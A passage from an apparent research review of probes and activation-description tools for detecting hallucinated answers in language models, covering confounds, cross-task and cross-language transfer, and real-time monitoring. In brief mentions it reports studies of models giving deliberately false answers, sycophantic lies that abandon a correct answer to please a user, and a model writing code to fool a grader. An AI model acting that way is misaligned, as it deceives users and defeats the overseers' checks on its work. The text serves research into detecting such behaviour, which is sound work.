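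Their error checks cover only claims about the text that the model was reading, which anyone can look up. There is no such record for claims about the model's own processing. An intervention can test some of those. When Claude Opus 4.6 had written the first line of a rhyming couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, and turned both versions into activations:

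change = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Adding a scaled version of this change to the model's activation at the end of the first line altered the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The description therefore captured something that influenced the next line, but not precisely enough to control it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards a description for letting the reconstructor tell which activation it came from, which even a false statement can do. The wrong Korean source, for example, still points to the right subject. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that any particular claim in a description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also examines this problem. The objection is sound, and it is strongest for claims about why a model did something,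 since those are the hardest to check.

Researchers have started to reduce these errors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbaliser against the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single one. This limited the growth of invented details in three families of open models and kept the descriptions about as useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model silently made something up. Using several layers and tokens at once was one of the changes that improved the results. Longer training made the descriptions worse on some of these tests.

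## Whether a probe reads how the answer was made

A probe can score well without detecting how a model produced its answers. The activations it uses also contain information about the question, the words written so far and the tokens the model is likely to write next, and any of these can help predict an error. To support the third premise, researchers have to rule out these other explanations for the probe's score.

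| What the probe may be reading | How to check |
|---|---|
| The difficulty of the question or topic | Predict errors from simple measures of difficulty, or from a different model's activations |
| The wording of the question or statement | Remove or swap the part of the prompt that the answer should depend on |
| The finished answer | Train a detector on the text alone, or let a different model read it |
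| The confidence visible in the output | Train a detector on token probabilities and repeated answers, then measure what the activations add |

Ashuach and colleagues checked whether probes were picking up difficulty and found that a different model's activations usually predicted errors about as well as the model's own. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small Qwen3 models write the conclusions of logical arguments. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, identified correct conclusions with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, so the errors were visible in the text. Before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt,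 predicted correctness better than every probe in the transfer tests.

A probe trained on labels assigned by keyword overlap can also succeed by detecting keywords. When the researchers labeled conclusions this way, 15.7% counted as correct, but only 5.5% did when two stronger language models applied a strict standard.

### What activations add to the output

The error detector built by Li and colleagues tests several of these stand-ins together. The researchers divided the prompt, the answer and the confidence signals into five blocks, then trained one predictor on each block and another to combine the five scores. Then they added a sixth score, from a probe, and measured the improvement:

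gain = AUROC(outputs and activations) − AUROC(outputs)

Both tasks came from cybersecurity. In the recall task, a model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. The other task was a multiple-choice test.

| Model and task | Outputs | Activations | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
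| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The largest gain was partly due to a weak baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, but the first version of the detector used only the text of the option it had picked. Including the full response raised the score for outputs to 0.7689 and reduced the gain to 0.0387. Leaving out the confidence signals increased the gain, which made the activations look more valuable, although the combined detector got worse.

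The gains on recall are small partly because the baselines already scored close to perfect. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826. The same numbers could appear in the training and test data, so a detector could learn which ones exist. Relative to the fullest baseline, activations closed about 14% of the gap to a perfect score on recall and 16–17% on multiple choice, so by that measure they were about equally useful on both tasks.

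The recall labels track how an answer was produced more closely than most labels do. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a catalogue number that did not exist, so the labels mark invented numbers and not mismatched ones. But a guessed number that happened to match a real entry would still count as correct. Li and colleagues also say they can't tell from their data how well the detector would work on numbers it had never seen.

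### A model that always answers yes

One way to keep a probe from reading the answer is to study a model that always gives the same answer. Villuri and colleagues showed Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions did. The other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%.

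A linear probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for argument structures absent from its training data. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave only 0.759, and a separate text encoder gave 0.642.

The probe still relied partly on the wording. A negated sentence may sound less plausible whatever the premises are. A probe could still score 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, and it scored 0.828 when they substituted premises from another problem. But when the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones and swapped the roles, so that the wrong thing did the action, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. In these cases, the activations must reflect how the conclusion relates to the premises.

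Much of this information was also available in the model's output scores. When the model has to choose between the two words, its answer depends on the margin between them:

m = score for YES − score for NO

The model answers YES if the margin m is above zero. The margin was positive on every trial, so the model always answered YES, but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to about the same level, mainly by shifting the margins down until they centred on zero.

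The probe's advantage over the margin shrank in larger models:

| Model | Margin | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

Both scores are close to 1 in the larger models, so the differences could not have been much bigger. On the 82 problems that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, a probe was still correct 63.4% of the time.

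The researchers used a second task to check that their probes did not find a signal on every task. The small model read a list of moves on a grid and judged whether an ant would end at a given position. Every wrong position was the right answer to another problem, so the position alone did not show whether it was correct, and a probe given only the position scored 0.500. With four to six moves, the probe scored 0.581 and the margin 0.538, which suggests that the model could hardly follow the route. With two or three moves, the scores rose to 0.704 and 0.587.

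These results all come from artificial tasks in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Villuri and colleagues did not alter any activations. Still, their small model shows why it is hard to detect how an answer originated. The model calculated something about whether each conclusion was valid, but it would have answered YES anyway. Because the answer did not depend on that calculation, it was not computed under the definitions used for origins. A detector that looked only for traces of a relevant calculation would wrongly classify the answer as computed.

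### A second model reading the same text

If a probe on one model can judge text that another model wrote, a good score does not show that the probe detects how the text was produced. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built such a probe to check responses based on retrieved passages. An "observer" model reads the passages, the question and the finished response, but writes nothing. The probe uses the observer's activations at a middle layer, averaged over the response, to estimate the chance that the response contains a claim the passages don't support.

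The researchers trained probes on 15,090 responses in which people had marked unsupported claims, and tested them on 2,700 others. Six models, including GPT-4 and several Llama 2 models, had written the responses. Four Qwen and Llama models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters served as observers, and the probes on these models reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894.

An observer scores a response using only the passages, the question, the response itself and what the observer has learned. Its score would therefore be the same whether the writer had copied a claim from memory, inferred it or made it up. A probe on the writer's activations has to outperform the observer before it can count as evidence about the writer's process.

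Earlier detectors that used the writer's own activations, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and the probes by Kossen and colleagues, scored 0.80 to 0.82 on responses from a Llama model in the same collection. The best observer probe scored 0.916 on responses by Llama 2 13B, but the training data and test conditions were different. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a probe on a writer's own activations under the same conditions, so these results don't show how much the writer's activations would have added.

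Length explains little of the observer's success. Length alone scored 0.664, and comparing only responses of similar length lowered the best probe's score from 0.894 to 0.881. Leaving one writer's responses out of the training data lowered the score by at most about 0.02. A bigger concern is that the six models that wrote the responses made unsupported claims at very different rates, from 9.3% to 55.8% of responses, so a probe can score higher by detecting which kind of model wrote a response. Within each model's responses, the best observer averaged 0.857.

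Asking the observers directly whether a response contained unsupported claims gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers tried only one untuned prompt, so better prompts might close some of the gap. They also caution that all six writers date from 2023 and that most of their evidence comes from one collection of responses with one set of marking rules.

The task favours an observer, because any capable reader can judge whether passages support a claim. An observer has less evidence when the answer is short and has no sources. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace and "Portland" as the birthplace of someone unknown. Both answers are names of cities, but the first may be an associated hallucination and the second a guess. An observer could know that "Chicago" is wrong, but it would have to infer from Obama's fame that the writer had some stored association. The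 writer's own activations would have the best chance of adding information in cases like this.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Even a probe that beats every reader of the text may have found information that plays no part in the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this with a problem whose possible intermediate steps are known exactly. They trained small networks to take a number N, a base B and a position D, and give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

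y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is about 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder is also 15. Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in their training data.

The formula suggests that a network might first find Bᴰ, then the quotient, then the remainder. At the token for D, linear probes explained essentially all the variation in Bᴰ and 96% of the variation in the quotient, while a linear formula based directly on N, B and D explained only 25% and 50%. These results seemed to confirm that the network follows those steps, but the probes also worked well on untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as on the trained ones. Some of the information was therefore easy to extract because of how the network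 encodes its input, even before training.

Darade and Thorat then tested what information passes from the token for D to the answer tokens by replacing it with information from a second problem. If this route carried the quotient, changing N or B in the second problem should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the second problem differed only in D, the network gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The route carried the requested position and nothing that depended on N or B, although the quotient was readable at the token where the route began.

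A wider search found that N, B and D mostly reach the answer by separate routes and combine there. Darade and Thorat do not explain how they combine, and do not rule out that the network uses something like the formula in that step. They claim only that these routes do not carry the quantities the probes found. The networks are almost certainly computing their answers, since they get new combinations right, but the probe results suggested the wrong method.

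The same kind of swap can test a single direction found by a probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a version for birth years in Llama 2 7B. A base prompt is about someone born in the 1920s, and a source prompt is about someone born in the 1980s. The researchers leave the base activation unchanged except along the direction v, where they insert the source's value:

new activation = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) × v

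Here v has length 1. If the model uses this direction to represent birth year, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. The paper argues that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to learn directions that fail such tests. For comparison, it uses a method that learns the direction from the effects of the swaps.

Directions that represent truth have given mixed results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a model that had learned in training to give false answers when a rival was present. A linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction, by up to 8.6% of their typical size, produced no true answers in 1,000 episodes at any strength. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked at 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B suppressed a true answer. Removing the probe's direction restored the true answer on none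 of them, while removing the direction for the false word restored it on 11. The comparison is uneven because removing the false word's direction directly weakens the competing answer.

Other truth directions do affect what a model writes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that directions specific to one domain changed a model's output more effectively than general ones.

Role-play can also show what a truth probe has learned. A model playing Aristotle may assert that the Sun orbits the Earth, and *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether this changes only the model's words or also what it represents as true. The paper uses statements now known to be false, and compares those that people of the character's time believed with those on the same topics that they rejected. If a probe scores the believed statements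 higher during the role-play, it must be responding to what the character would endorse and not to present-day truth. Studies of origin need an equivalent comparison between answers that are equally true and differ only in how the model produced them.

A model may also hold information that does not affect whether it answers. Some questions, such as ones about the distant future, have no known answer. A linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separated these questions from answerable ones with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. Yet the model declined to answer 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals hardly followed the distinction.

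This is a large gap between what a probe can find and what the model does, but the 97.4% may overstate what the model represents, because hypothetical and subjective questions are worded differently from trivia and a probe could learn that difference in style. No intervention tested whether the direction influences refusals, and a small, 3-billion-parameter language model judged which responses were refusals.

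### Turning activations into words

Methods that describe activations in words face the same problem of stand-ins, and a second problem because the model that writes the description has its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such descriptions reveal anything about the model under study beyond the text that model was given.

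Two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), came before the natural language autoencoders used in the case of Claude and the rigged tool. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second model while that model processes a question about it. LIT trains the second model to answer questions about activations. A typical test takes the activations from a text that mentions a country and asks for its currency. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the source of the activations and the second model, LIT averaged 64% over six tasks and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when it received the original text and no activations. Ministral 8B scored 68% with the text alone, 61% with LIT and 27% with Patchscopes.

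The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. The activations can therefore serve as an encoded copy of the prompt, and a description of them may contain only what the second model would generate from the prompt itself.

To separate the two models' knowledge, they trained the model under study on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a made-up favourite food. The describing model had no such training, and both methods scored 0% on all six attributes. When they reversed the roles, so that only the describing model had learned about the people, it gave the "right" attributes 12–50% of the time from the activations of a model that had never learned them. Some of these would be lucky guesses, as each attribute had at most ten options,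 but the descriptions clearly drew partly on the describing model's own knowledge.

The score of 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fact can be stored in a model's weights without appearing in the activations that a method uses. In a related test, a linear probe trained directly on activations recovered only 18–38% of the attributes, so the activations may have contained little for a description to convey. The experiments mostly used questions and answers and models of about 8 billion parameters, and they leave open whether larger models would describe activations more faithfully.

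Later work at Anthropic tested newer tools on why a model did something, the question that matters most for origin. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to find unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts. In one example, Google's Gemma made a coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names. The system then edited the prompt, for instance by renaming the parameters, and sampled 30 responses to measure whether the behaviour changed, which let the researchers check what had caused it.

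Claude Opus 4.8 tried to predict the results of these edits. One version of the predictor saw only the transcript. Others could also examine the studied model's activations up to five times with a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations. None of these tools improved the predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for two studied models and three families of predictor.

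The tools sometimes helped. In the coding example, the autoencoder's description included the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. But elsewhere the descriptions missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, and these errors cancelled out the gains. The descriptions usually mentioned the cause and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never mentioned that one had led to the other.

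Karvonen and colleagues still defend using these tools. They say most of the behaviour they tested was simple, whereas Anthropic's safety reports use the tools to investigate more complicated conduct, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent concealment more distinctly than the reason for a coding slip. The tools can also turn up explanations that nobody had thought to look for. But the researchers treat claims about causes as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations, and they note that most cases in the safety reports aren't compared with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone.

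## How well the signals carry over to new tasks, languages and models

Researchers train most detectors on questions with an answer key, but people want to use them where no key exists. The fourth premise is that a detector still works there. The new setting can differ from the training data in several ways:

- New topic: the detector learned from questions about cities and now gets questions about athletes.
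- New type of task: it learned from trivia and now gets mathematics.
- New language: it gets similar questions in Hindi instead of English.
- Longer text: it learned from answers of a word or two and now gets paragraphs, with the answer somewhere inside.
- Retrained model: the developer has trained the model further, which may have moved the signal.
- Different model: it gets activations from another network.

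A detector that still works after one kind of change may fail after another. A change of topic usually doesn't affect how a model produces its answer, since it probably recalls an athlete's birthplace in much the same way as a city's country. Azaria and Mitchell tested only this kind of change when they trained on five subjects and tested on a sixth. A change from trivia to mathematics does affect how the model produces its answer. A probe trained on one model may not run on another at all. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token and Gemma 2 9B uses 3,584, so a probe's weights for one do not fit the other.

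### Signals at the answer itself

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that information about errors is concentrated at the tokens of the answer. They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer in free text, then picked out the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In the instruction-trained Mistral, a probe at the last token of the response detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71 for trivia and 0.74 for mathematics. At the last token of the exact answer, the scores were 0.85 and 0.92. A detector that always uses the last token of the response could therefore get worse just because the model adds a sentence after its answer.

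The researchers then trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. The tasks included trivia, mathematics, film reviews and working out what a pronoun refers to. Most scores were above 0.5, but the scoring was generous:

score = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

By this measure, a probe that ranked answers in exactly the wrong order would get a perfect score, even though a user would not know to reverse the ranking. The researchers also used the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset. Even with these advantages, the probes rarely did better than a simple signal from the output, the lowest token score within the exact answer.

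The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills. Probes carried over among three sets of factual questions and among three tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" signals rather than a universal one. They could not explain why probes trained on trivia also worked on mathematics, but not the reverse. Li and colleagues point out that the comparison controlled for only one output signal, so a fuller baseline might also account for some of the remaining transfer.

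Errors also differ within a single task. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise the pattern among those answers from the activations behind just one of them. The probes' AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying those on which the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer. This fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that guesses are easier to detect than false associations.

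### One truth direction or many

Other researchers have argued that models represent truth along one direction shared by many subjects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) provides some support. It reports that, in Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU itself. That would be surprising if each task had its own signal, though exam questions may just be noisier training data.

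The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Orgad and colleagues predicted whether a model's own answers were right, whereas most work on truth directions uses statements that researchers supply. A model could represent the truth of what it reads consistently even if it makes many kinds of errors in its own answers.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tries to reconcile the two positions. It tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B, each trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). The probes scored above 0.95 on their own kind and worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the data did well on all of it, including the sycophantic lies. The paper concludes that a failed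 transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction, because training on one kind of example may not find it.

That conclusion is right, but the joint probe might add up several separate directions rather than capture a single notion of truth, as the paper also notes. In one of its datasets, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, and true statements were labeled as lies because they broke that instruction. A probe that classifies both this dataset and the ordinary ones correctly can't be measuring simply whether a statement is true.

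Earlier studies had found that probes for different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions and took this as evidence of separate signals. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* replaces the ordinary angle between two probes a and b with a weighted version:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here Σ describes how the activations in the test data vary together. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The close fit is less surprising given that the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe works on that data, another that ranks the examples similarly must work too. Still, the result shows that two directions can look unrelated by angle yet produce similar scores, so the earlier angles were weak evidence for separate signals.

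The number of steps also affects how well a signal carries over. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B statements that it could check by recall, counting or arithmetic. A probe trained on one-step equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored 0.96 on simple facts about cities. Arithmetic and recall can therefore share a signal, at least when the model is judging a finished statement.

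The signal carried over less well when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so they still had a detectable signal. With two cities, the model can check each one separately without counting, which may be why the shorter task behaved like recall. Probes trained on two-step equations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones, but there the activations of true and false equations overlapped heavily, so even a probe trained on the harder equations would have had little signal to detect. Poulis and colleagues note that the harder statements were longer and that they did not check whether the model itself could judge them.

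### From trivia to mathematics

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used probes on the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Like Cox and colleagues, they used a difference of averages as the probe's direction. They trained the probes on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and tested them on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

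The direction carried over to other factual questions and to simple arithmetic, where it scored 0.78 to 0.86. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, it scored only 0.50 to 0.60. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that a predictor trained on trivia did very well on arithmetic but poorly on word problems. Transfer therefore seems to depend on whether a problem takes several steps, not on whether it involves numbers.

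A predictor that used only the text of the question, through a separate embedding model, scored 0.34 to 0.53 on simple arithmetic, so the activations must have contained information that carries over better than the wording does. But Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted success on simple arithmetic better than the probe of its activations did, with an AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.835.

Despite the failure on word problems, a model's activations can contain information about whether it will solve them, though a direction learned from trivia may not pick it up. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes on two Qwen models specialised in mathematics predicted success on GSM8K before the model wrote anything, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78. A predictor based on the words in the question scored 0.54 to 0.58.

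Detectors can also transfer between tasks within mathematics. Those that Sun and colleagues trained on bare sums did almost as well on the steps of word problems as detectors trained on those steps. Both tasks involved addition, though the surrounding text differed.

Some signals fail on a new task even when classifiers are retrained for it. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured how much each MLP changed the model's predicted next token, as a rough indicator of how much stored knowledge the model was using. Classifiers based on this measure predicted correctness on TriviaQA with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77, but new classifiers trained for MMLU scored only 0.54 to 0.56. Other features of the same models predicted correctness on MMLU much better. Liu and colleagues suspect that the measure failed there because MMLU is multiple choice.

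### Reasoning models and retrained models

There is less evidence about models trained to write long reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues included one, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Its probe scored 0.735 on trivia and 0.552 on GSM8K. But they prompted it like the other models, without instructions suited to reasoning, so these scores don't show whether the signal carries over to long chains of thought.

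*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports an AUROC above 0.9 for a model of the same type and size on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The training and test questions came from the same dataset. A reasoning model can therefore contain a strong signal of correctness, but this result doesn't show whether a probe developed on ordinary answers would find it.

Further training can rearrange the signals inside a model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared Llama models before and after they were trained as chat assistants. In the original 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the scores were 0.59 and 0.62. A transfer test on one version of a model is therefore poor evidence about the next. The researchers trained new probes for each version, so the comparison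 does not show how an old probe would perform after an update.

Researchers usually have to train a new probe for a different model or find a way to translate the activations. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) describes Prompt Embedding Probes, a method by Mrykhin and Malykh that remained effective across models but still had problems across datasets. Success across models also doesn't settle where the signal comes from, since the models may find the same questions hard, as in the tests by Ashuach and colleagues.

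### New languages

Singh tested whether probes still work on Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in India type. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. On Hinglish, probes trained on English scored 0.876 to 0.939, and those trained on Hindi scored 0.939 to 0.991.

These scores probably overstate how well the signal transfers. Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing content words in the Hindi ones, aiming for 40%, so the Hindi probes were trained on another version of the same questions. Correct answers were also rare in some conditions. Mistral 7B got only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions right by Singh's measure.

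The English-trained probes had also been trained on English versions of about half the Hinglish questions, because the English set matched part of the Hindi one. At the end of the answer, they scored higher on Hinglish (0.92 to 0.94) than on English (0.81 to 0.89). The Hinglish labels were probably easier to predict as well. These labels depended on how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, so a correct reply in the wrong language could count as an error. A probe could then score well partly by detecting which language the model was using.

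*MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) covered more languages. Its detector summarises activations from many layers and judges question-and-answer pairs that the researchers supply. With Mistral 7B, it scored 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. Scores were lower for languages less well represented in the model's training, and Alvi and colleagues suggest that the model has learned too little in Amharic to provide a clear signal. But it is unclear from the paper whether the detector was trained only on English, as a test of transfer would require. The questions in the other languages were also machine-translated from English, so they may not reflect how people write in those languages.

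### The results together

In this table, the score before each arrow is for new examples of the kind used in training, and the score after it is for the changed task or language. The Hinglish scores come from probes at the end of the answer.

| Signal | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues: question-only probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Trivia | Countries of cities | 0.826 → 0.880 |
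| Same probe | Trivia | Simple arithmetic | 0.826 → 0.835 |
| Same probe | Trivia | GSM8K | 0.826 → 0.499 |
| Same method, 32B reasoning model | Trivia | GSM8K | 0.735 → 0.552 |
| Poulis and colleagues: truth probe, Llama 3.1 8B | One-step equations | Simple facts | High → 0.96 |
| Same method | Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | Near 1 → 0.57 |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*: truth probe, Llama 3.3 70B | One of five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | Above 0.95 → about 0.55 |
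| Liu and colleagues: change made by MLPs | Trivia, then retrained on MMLU | MMLU | 0.72–0.77 → 0.54–0.56 |
| Singh: error probe, three models | English | Hinglish | 0.81–0.89 → 0.92–0.94 |
| Same method | Hindi | Hinglish | 0.97–0.99 → 0.96–0.99 |
| Alvi and colleagues: multi-layer detector, Mistral 7B | Training languages unclear | French, Bangla, Amharic | 0.984 (English) → 0.962, 0.891, 0.785 |

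### Why probes transfer poorly

Orgad and colleagues propose that models fail through many separate mechanisms, each with its own signal. If so, a probe should still work when the wording changes within a skill but fail on a new skill, however many other skills it was trained on. Transfer among factual datasets and from bare sums to word problems fits this prediction, but transfer from one-step equations to facts and from trivia to simple arithmetic does not.

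This explanation is hard to test with answers labeled only as right or wrong. Wrong answers to trivia questions are often guesses about unfamiliar subjects, while errors in word problems are probably more often slips in a calculation. A perfect detector of missing knowledge would therefore do well at predicting errors in trivia and fail in word problems, despite working correctly in both. So if a detector trained to predict correctness transfers poorly between tasks, that is only weak evidence that a detector of guesses would too. To find out, researchers would need to label guesses in both tasks.

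A probe may have learned a quirk of its training data. If so, it should fail when the format changes, even within one skill, and a detector that sees only the text should often do as well. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect on similar statements but scored close to zero when the statements contained "not", because they had learned something tied to the form of the sentence. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. On small test sets, predictors that use only the text can also match or beat probes. For one of the Qwen mathematics models, a predictor based on the words of AIME questions scored 0.840, against 0.765 for a linear probe. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) raises the same concern about probes meant to distinguish kinds of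 reasoning, a task similar to detecting improvised answers.

Too little variety in training would also produce poor transfer. If so, scores on an unfamiliar type of task should rise as researchers add other types to the training data. More examples of the same type don't seem to help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues matched their full trivia results using 2,560 of about 48,500 questions, but the score on GSM8K stayed near chance at every training size. More variety may help. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets worked reliably across tasks.

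The joint training in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is a weaker test of whether a probe can handle varied examples, because every kind of example in the test also appeared in training. As with the circuit classifier CRV, success may only mean that the probe has learned a separate signal for each kind. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* recommends training on the most diverse data possible and warns that a broadly trained detector may still miss a new kind of deception.

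## Detecting improvised answers while the model is writing

When a model drafts a legal memo, a warning about an invented court case is most useful before the lawyer relies on the citation. A detector that works this early can use only the tokens already written. It must also add little to the cost of running the model and raise few false alarms. The system needs a useful way to respond to a warning, such as declining to answer, looking the matter up, or redoing a calculation with a tool.

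### Before, during and after the answer

An early signal gives a system more options, but it contains less information about the particular answer.

| Signal | When it is available | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question | Before the first word | Very small |
| Token probabilities | As the model writes each token | Almost none |
| Token-level probe | As the model writes each token | Small |
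| Probe at the end of the answer | After the answer | Very small |
| Repeated sampling | After several answers | Five to ten times the computation |
| Circuit tracing | After the answer | Hours of human work per prompt, or heavy computation if automated |

A probe on the question would let a system search for the facts before it writes anything. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) defines what such a probe should estimate, which is the chance of an error averaged over all the answers the model might give:

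risk(x) = Σ P(a | x) × (1 if a is wrong, 0 if a is right)

If a model gives the right date in seven runs out of ten and a wrong one in the other three, the risk score is 0.3 for every run. We therefore cannot use it to tell whether a particular user received the right date.

A probe at the end can take the answer into account, as Gemma's own confidence signal does. But the user may have read the answer by then, unless the system holds it back.

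Repeated sampling is especially hard to use on long answers, because a paragraph may contain a dozen names and dates that each need checking. Only token probabilities and probes require little enough compute to use on every token.

### Running a probe on a busy service

A probe uses activations that the model has already calculated, so it adds little computation. Getting those activations to the probe in time is harder. Software that serves language models combines many users' requests in one pass, and the mix changes at every step. Much of the work in *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a library for running probes on live models, is keeping track of which activation belongs to which user.

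The library can make the model wait for the probe's result before it continues, which allows the probe to stop the answer but slows the model down. It can also run the probe alongside the model without delaying it, but the model may then write more text before the warning arrives. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, the probe stops the answer at least one token late even when the model waits for it. A name or a year may be only a few tokens long, so the user could see all of it unless the system holds back the latest tokens.

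Khatri found that eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token when running GPT-2 on a laptop, about 2.7% of the time the model took to produce each token. The share would be larger on the faster chips that companies use, but Khatri gives no figures for those.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI attached a probe with about 350,000 parameters to the company's 501-billion-parameter model, Beam, and scored every token. With 64 people using the model at once, output slowed by 0.6%. That figure doesn't include the expense of the additional graphics processor that ran the probe. This probe was built to detect harmful hacking, but one of the same size trained to detect guesses should need about the same resources to run.

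### Probes for invented names, dates and citations

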